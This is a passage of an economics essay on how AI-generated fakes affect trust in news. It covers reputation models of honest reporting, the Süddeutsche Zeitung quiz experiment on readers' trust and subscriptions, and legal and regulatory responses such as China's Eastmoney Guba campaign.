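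In *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, Germani and Spitale (2026) argue that the label gives readers the wrong information. Their example is a research team that uses a language model to tidy its prose and checks every claim itself. A label on the finished paper would reveal that AI was involved but not that the team had verified the facts. They would rather have authors describe how they used AI. That works for honest authors, but a forger could write a reassuring description just as easily, which makes such descriptions cheap talk.

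People whose work is wrongly labeled as AI-made have few ways to correct the label. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reviewed platform policies and found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let users appeal such labels. YouTube has since begun to let creators remove labels applied by its own detection system, but not those based on stronger evidence such as Content Credentials.

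### Signed company announcements

Companies can already attach Content Credentials to their announcements, since the standard covers PDFs as well as video. Regulators have so far relied on controlling who can log in to filing systems, as the SEC does with EDGAR Next. No published study has measured whether signed records affect share prices.

Such an effect might be very small for formal announcements. If traders are already 99% confident in a company's own filing, a signature can raise the price response to news worth 5% only from 4.95% to 5%. Daily prices normally vary by 2%, so a researcher would need about 25,000 signed announcements and as many unsigned ones to detect that 0.05-point difference reliably. Using five-minute prices would cut this to about 250 of each, but only if all the announcements contained equally important news, and they never do. Trading in response to filings did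 not change after the Seeking Alpha scandal, which also suggests that traders have little doubt for a signature to remove.

The gain could be larger for material that reaches investors outside official channels, such as a clip of a chief executive on a social network. If traders thought such a clip was only 60% likely to be real, a verified signature could raise the price response to the same news from 3% to 5%. Researchers could detect a change of that size with daily prices and about 16 signed and 16 unsigned clips. But the companies that sign first may be those that investors already trust most, so a simple comparison would mistake the effect of their reputation for the effect of the signature. A stock exchange could avoid this by requiring signatures from a randomly chosen half of its companies first.

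## Reputation as a guarantee: the Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

Investors can use a signature to find out which company released a video, but not whether the company's claims are true. One reason to believe a company or a newspaper is that customers who catch it lying may stop paying, whereas an impostor has no customers to lose. In the early 1980s economists worked out how large that potential loss must be to keep a source honest. In 2025 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a German newspaper, let researchers test whether AI fakes make readers value a trusted source more.

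### When honesty pays

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would keep a seller honest if no court enforced promises and managers put no value on honesty itself. They assumed that customers talk to one another freely, so a seller who cheats one of them loses them all. But if competition has pushed the price down to cost, the seller earns nothing on future sales, so the threat of losing them doesn't deter cheating. Sellers stay honest only if the price is far enough above cost that the profits they would lose exceed the one-off gain from cheating.

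For a source of news, the equivalent of those profits is the reputation premium, the extra income it earns over time because people believe it. The source stays honest as long as

G < s × P × δ / (1 − δ)

Here G is the one-off gain from a lie, s is the chance that readers find out, P is the yearly premium, and δ is the value today of a dollar received next year. With a premium of $1 million a year and δ = 0.9, the future premiums are worth $9 million today. If readers discover half of all lies, a lie is profitable when it brings in more than $4.5 million.

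Declining sources have less to lose. If the newspaper also has a 20% chance of closing each year, δ is effectively 0.72 and the future premium is worth only $2.6 million. Its owners may then prefer to exploit its reputation while they still can.

The gain from a lie can also grow with the price, because a cheat sells at the same high price as an honest firm and usually sells more. Klein and Leffler showed that a large enough premium still deters cheating as long as the cheat doesn't expand output too much. At a real interest rate of 5%, the increase has to stay below 20 times what the firm would have sold honestly. Few factories could exceed that limit, but a person who trades on a false report can borrow to make the bet larger. Someone who knew a headline would lift share prices by 6%, as the false tariff headline did, could make $9 million on a $150 million position, and a newspaper's income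 from readers does not grow to match such gains.

### What the premium has to cover

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculated how large the premium must be. The published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983), makes the same argument. Buyers judge a firm by the quality it delivered in the previous period, so a firm can cut quality and still charge the old price for one period. Shapiro called this milking a reputation. The lowest price at which milking doesn't pay is

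p = c + r × (c − c₀)

where c is the cost of good quality, c₀ is the cost of the worst quality on sale, and r is the interest rate for one period.

Suppose checked news costs $100 a year per reader, unchecked news costs $40, and the interest rate is 10%. Checked news must then sell for at least $106 to keep the source honest. If readers have only an even chance of noticing a drop in quality each year, the price must be $112. If they always notice but take three years, it must be about $120. Readers therefore have to pay more when a source is harder to check.

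A newcomer can't charge any of these prices, because nobody knows yet that its news is good. In Shapiro's model, it must first sell at a loss, charging $40 for a product that costs $100 to make. It recovers the $60 from later premiums of $6 a year, so it makes no excess profit over its lifetime.

Shapiro (1982) pointed out in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good quality only after a delay. Sellers who set their quality once and for all set it lower than they would if buyers could see it.

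### Honest mistakes as cover for liars

Liars are harder to catch when honest sources also make mistakes. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, studied insiders and market gurus whose announcements move prices. If their private information were always right, a single false announcement would expose a liar. Because it is sometimes wrong, listeners can't tell whether a failed prediction was a lie or an honest mistake. A dishonest speaker can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without listeners ever becoming certain of it.

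Invented merger rumours can be hard to detect, since only a third of the rumours in Ahern and Sosyura's sample came true. Suppose a reporter invents every rumour and one in twenty comes true by chance. Readers who start out thinking honesty and fraud equally likely would still see a 41% chance of honesty after one failed rumour. It would take nine failures in a row to make them 95% sure of fraud. If the reporter invented only half of the rumours, readers would need to see about 60 rumours on average to be that sure, and each can take a year to prove false.

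Wu (2006) and a co-author found that the manipulators in SEC stock manipulation cases were typically people likely to be well informed, such as company insiders and brokers, which fits the emphasis on insiders.

### A quiz for newspaper readers

More fakes could strengthen or weaken the incentive to be honest. The premium shrinks if readers stop believing any source, but grows if they turn from doubtful sources to trusted ones. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which had about 285,000 online subscribers in 2024.

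Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the newspaper invited subscribers by email and 1% of its website's visitors by pop-up to take a short quiz, and 17,199 people took it. The researchers showed a random half of them three pairs of pictures, each with one real photograph and one AI image, and asked which was made by AI. The other half saw the same real photographs next to the originals from which the AI images had been made, and had to name the country where each photograph was taken.

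People who took the AI quiz got 28% of the answers right. Each question had four options, so guessing would have given 25%. In the country quiz, people got 88% right.

| Measure | Level without the AI quiz | Effect of the AI quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about misinformation (0 to 6) | 5.5 | +0.22 |
| Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (0 to 3) | 2.91 | −0.02 |
| Trust in the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF | 2.80 | −0.02 |
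| Trust in the tabloid *Bild* | 0.82 | −0.05 |
| Trust in Instagram | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| Trust in TikTok | 0.26 | −0.02 |
| Trust in X | 0.25 | −0.03 |
| Daily visits to the newspaper's pages, first three days | 4.7 | +0.11 |
| Subscribers remaining after five months | 96% | +1.2 percentage points |

*Campante and colleagues' estimates, rounded. The level of visits is the average for both groups. The last two rows cover about 6,000 people whose accounts the researchers could follow.*

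Campante and colleagues (2025) found that concern rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, although it was already near the top of the scale. Trust in every outlet fell, including the newspaper that ran the quiz, with an overall drop of 0.1 standard deviations.

People who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more often over the next three days, or about one extra visit per person every nine days. The increase shrank steadily and was indistinguishable from zero after the first five days. It came from political and economic news, not sport, and from people who already read a lot, while light readers did not change their habits.

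The effect on subscriptions lasted longer than the effect on visits. The average cancellation rate implies that roughly 126 of about 3,080 subscribers in the country quiz group cancelled within five months, compared with 90 in the AI quiz group. That is about 30% fewer, which Campante and colleagues round to a third. The proportional gap was about as large after two months as after five, so people who had taken the AI quiz kept cancelling less often even after their visits returned to normal.

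### How a source can gain while losing trust

Campante and colleagues explain the result with a model in which readers prefer outlets whose reports stray less from the truth, as measured by variance. AI fakes increase an outlet's variance by Δ, but a trustworthy outlet can limit the increase to α × Δ, with α between 0 and 1, for example by checking pictures before it publishes them.

In an invented example, readers divide their attention between a newspaper and a social network in proportion to each source's accuracy, measured as one divided by its variance. The newspaper has a variance of 1 and the network has a variance of 2, so the newspaper gets 67% of their attention. If fakes then raise the network's variance to 3, the newspaper's share rises to 75%.

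| How well the newspaper limits the damage | Its new variance | Its share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Well (α = 0.25) | 1.25 | 71% |
| Moderately (α = 0.5) | 1.5 | 67% |
| Not at all (α = 1) | 2 | 60% |

In the top row, the newspaper has become less accurate, so readers are right to trust it less, but they read it more because the alternative has worsened faster. An outlet that can't keep fakes out loses both trust and readers.

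Campante and colleagues also let outlets choose how much to spend on limiting the damage and what price to charge. More misinformation generally leads outlets to invest more in trustworthiness, and the most trustworthy ones can charge more and still sell more. This raises P in the honesty condition above, so a lie would have to bring in more to be profitable.

The trust ratings partly support this account. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by less than 1%, compared with about 12% for X and about 6% for Instagram. But among the people whose visits the researchers could follow, trust in X and TikTok did not measurably fall, so their extra visits are hard to attribute to lost trust in those two networks.

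The experiment did not support the prediction about prices. People who took the AI quiz were willing to pay no more for news than the others, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a rise of much more than 1%. The newspaper gained by keeping subscribers, and Campante and colleagues value that gain at €456,000 a year. This is about what the newspaper would earn by keeping an extra 1.1% of its online subscribers at €145 each, so the researchers seem to assume that all online subscribers would respond as the quiz takers did. If the gain recurred every year, it would be worth €4.1 million at the same discount factor of 0.9.

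### How far the result reaches

Nearly all participants (94%) were subscribers, and participants rated the newspaper 2.9 out of 3 on average before being warned about AI. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how loyal readers behave. It included only 1,004 non-subscribers, so it is very weak evidence about anyone else and can't show whether fakes drive new readers to a newspaper they don't yet know or trust.

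Other research suggests that many would go elsewhere. Rasul (2025), in *It's All Fake News*, cites earlier work in which people who grew sceptical of news outlets turned to alternative channels. Harvey, in *Pink slime alert*, describes a study of websites that imitate local newspapers and rely heavily on AI. The study, led by Kevin DeLuca of Yale University, found that almost half of readers preferred these sites to traditional news sites. An outlet earns no premium for being trustworthy if readers can't recognise that it is or don't care.

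The subscription estimate is also imprecise. It rests on a difference of about 37 cancellations, and the data are consistent with anything from 8 to 65, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than a third.

A surprisingly hard puzzle might bring people back to a website whatever its subject, and 65% of the people who took the AI quiz rated its difficulty at 5 or 6 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 1.5% of those who took the country quiz. Campante and colleagues saw no difference in behaviour between people who found the country quiz harder and those who found it easier. But hardly anybody found that quiz really hard, so this comparison can't rule out difficulty as an explanation. They did rule out some other explanations, since participants did not read more articles about AI afterwards and the extra visits did not come through links on social media.

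One of the researchers, Felix Hagemeister, is a data scientist at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, according to beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*. The newspaper has a commercial interest in a finding that fakes help its business. But Campante (2025), in *AI Misinformation and Trust in News*, registered the plan before the experiment began and listed browsing and subscriptions among the main outcomes, so the researchers did not pick them after seeing the data. The plan called for 20,000 participants, and slightly fewer took part.

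In February 2026 the researchers surveyed a different sample and found no effect of the AI quiz on concern or on trust in any outlet. With 1,683 people, the survey would probably have detected an effect on concern half as large as the original one. Average concern was also no higher than a year earlier, so the effect had not disappeared because people who hadn't taken the quiz had become as concerned as those who had. Readers may need frequent reminders to value a trusted newspaper more, though actual fakes in the news could provide them.

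A larger trial could settle some of these questions. The AEA RCT Registry entry *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025) describes an experiment the same team ran with the same newspaper in September and October 2025. One group of subscribers got an email linking to an article on how to spot deepfake videos, with a quiz. Another group got an email about a different story, and the rest got no email. The researchers first planned for about 100,000 subscribers and then raised the number to 150,000, according to the registry's change log. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results, and the researchers reported none when they presented their work in July 2026.

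Even a trial of 150,000 people may be too small to detect an effect, because many of them will not have opened the email. If 4% of subscribers normally cancel within five months, comparing groups of 50,000 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.35 percentage points or more. If only a tenth of recipients took the quiz and it changed their cancellation rate by 1.2 points, the difference across the whole group would be 0.12 points, and the trial would probably miss it.

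### Mistakes, strangers and throwaway accounts

The honesty condition concerns lies, but a trusted outlet can also spread a false report by mistake. CNBC and Reuters had valuable reputations to protect when they repeated the false tariff headline in April 2025. Suppose an outlet thinks a headline is 90% likely to be true. Waiting to check it would cost $50,000 because viewers would go to a faster rival, and airing a false story would cost $200,000 in lost trust. The expected cost of an error is $20,000, so the outlet airs the headline without checking. It would wait only if an error cost it more than $500,000. The outlet doesn't bear traders' losses, which may be far larger than that.

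Reputation also does little for truthful people whom nobody knows. Shapiro's newcomer can accept a loss at the start because it expects many years of sales. A witness who films a single important event has no later sales to expect, and new freelancers on Freelancer.com had no reviews to show when cover letters lost their value. An established source can help by checking the material and publishing it under its own name, as the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* did with the Panama Papers, a huge set of documents about offshore companies leaked by an anonymous source. Readers didn't need to know the source, because an error would have damaged the newspaper's own reputation.

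Reputation is harder to use as a guarantee for anonymous accounts. Klein and Leffler assumed that buyers know which firm made a product and that a firm caught cheating can't start again in the same industry under a new name. On social media, anybody can start again under a new name. An owner who can replace an account for free loses nothing when readers stop believing it, so P is zero and reputation gives the owner no reason to forgo a profitable lie.

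An account can still build a reputation if its owner keeps the same name for long enough. An account with hundreds of thousands of followers may earn its owner advertising or subscription income, which the owner could lose even if followers don't know who they are. At $20,000 a year, the future income is worth $180,000 when δ is 0.9. The risk of losing it might deter the owner from a small fraud, but not from one that moves a large company's share price.

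### Legal penalties as a substitute

Courts can supply the threat that a throwaway account lacks. Adding an expected fine F to the honesty condition gives

G < s × (P × δ / (1 − δ) + F)

For the newspaper with a future premium worth $9 million and half of all lies caught, a fine of $1 million raises the limit on the gain from lying that can be deterred only from $4.5 million to $5 million. For an owner with no premium, the fine is the only deterrent. If a lie brings in $100,000 and investigators catch one liar in ten, the fine has to exceed $1 million, and the liar has to be able to pay it. A prison sentence would deter people who couldn't pay.

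In a survey of research on enforcing contracts that don't cover every eventuality, MacLeod concludes that the threat of losing repeat customers is not generally the most efficient method and that better law can often raise output.

Legal standards can also make a reputation cheaper to maintain. In Shapiro's model, a law that bans the worst products reduces what a firm can gain by cutting quality while still charging for its reputation. If the cheapest legal news cost $70 a year per reader to produce instead of $40, the premium on checked news would fall from $6 to $3, and a newcomer's first-year loss would fall from $60 to $30. But readers who were content with the cheaper news would lose out, and someone would have to decide which journalism is too poor to publish.

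Prosecutors face the problem that Benabou and Laroque identified, because a liar can claim an honest mistake in court as well as to readers. Benabou and Laroque suggest that restrictions on trading by insiders may be needed when truthfulness is hard to verify. Such restrictions remove most of the gain G and are easier to enforce, since brokers keep records of trades and nobody has to prove what the speaker believed.

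### Rules that also silence true reports

Governments can instead try to remove false statements directly. In 2023, China's internet regulators ran a campaign against false negative claims about companies. It covered Eastmoney Guba, the country's largest social media site for investors. *The Costs of Silence* (Chi and Ke, 2025) examines what happened to the site's influencers (users whose posts reach many investors) and to the companies they discussed.

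Regulators were more likely to delete the accounts of influencers who had been more negative. Compared with ordinary active users, the remaining influencers became more positive in tone and began posting less. Their positive posts fell by about 7% and their negative ones by about 1%. The smaller fall in negative posts is odd because the campaign targeted them, but the remaining influencers may not have written many to begin with.

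To find out whether investors were better informed afterwards, Chi and Ke looked at share prices around earnings announcements. If investors already know that a company is doing badly, its price falls before the announcement and hardly moves on the day. Suppose bad results lower the price by 10% in total, and critics' posts used to cause 6 points of that fall in advance, leaving 4 for the day itself. If the critics stop posting and only 3 points come early, the price will fall by 7 points on the day.

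Chi and Ke found that after the campaign, the prices of the companies most exposed to it reacted more strongly to earnings announcements, but only when the news was bad. Prices also became less informative about future earnings, whether the news was good or bad. A campaign that had mostly removed falsehoods should have had the opposite effects.

A rule that removes posts can make the remaining ones more reliable and still leave investors knowing less. Suppose 80 of 100 negative posts are true, and regulators remove 18 of the 20 false ones along with 32 of the true ones. Then 96% of the remaining posts are true, up from 80%, but investors see only 48 true warnings instead of 80.

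Chi and Ke caution that their findings may not hold outside China. The regulators did not say which companies they were protecting, so Chi and Ke had to estimate which were most exposed and match them with similar companies. They checked their classification against the accounts that regulators later deleted and found that hidden differences between the two groups were unlikely to explain the results. The campaign also targeted only negative claims, so the study provides little evidence about a rule that would treat praise and criticism alike.

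German regulators showed a similar bias in the Wirecard case, when they filed a complaint against journalists whose accusations were true. The disclosure rule behind the SEC's Seeking Alpha cases left less room for such bias, because it didn't stop unpaid critics from posting or require the SEC to judge anyone's opinion of a company.
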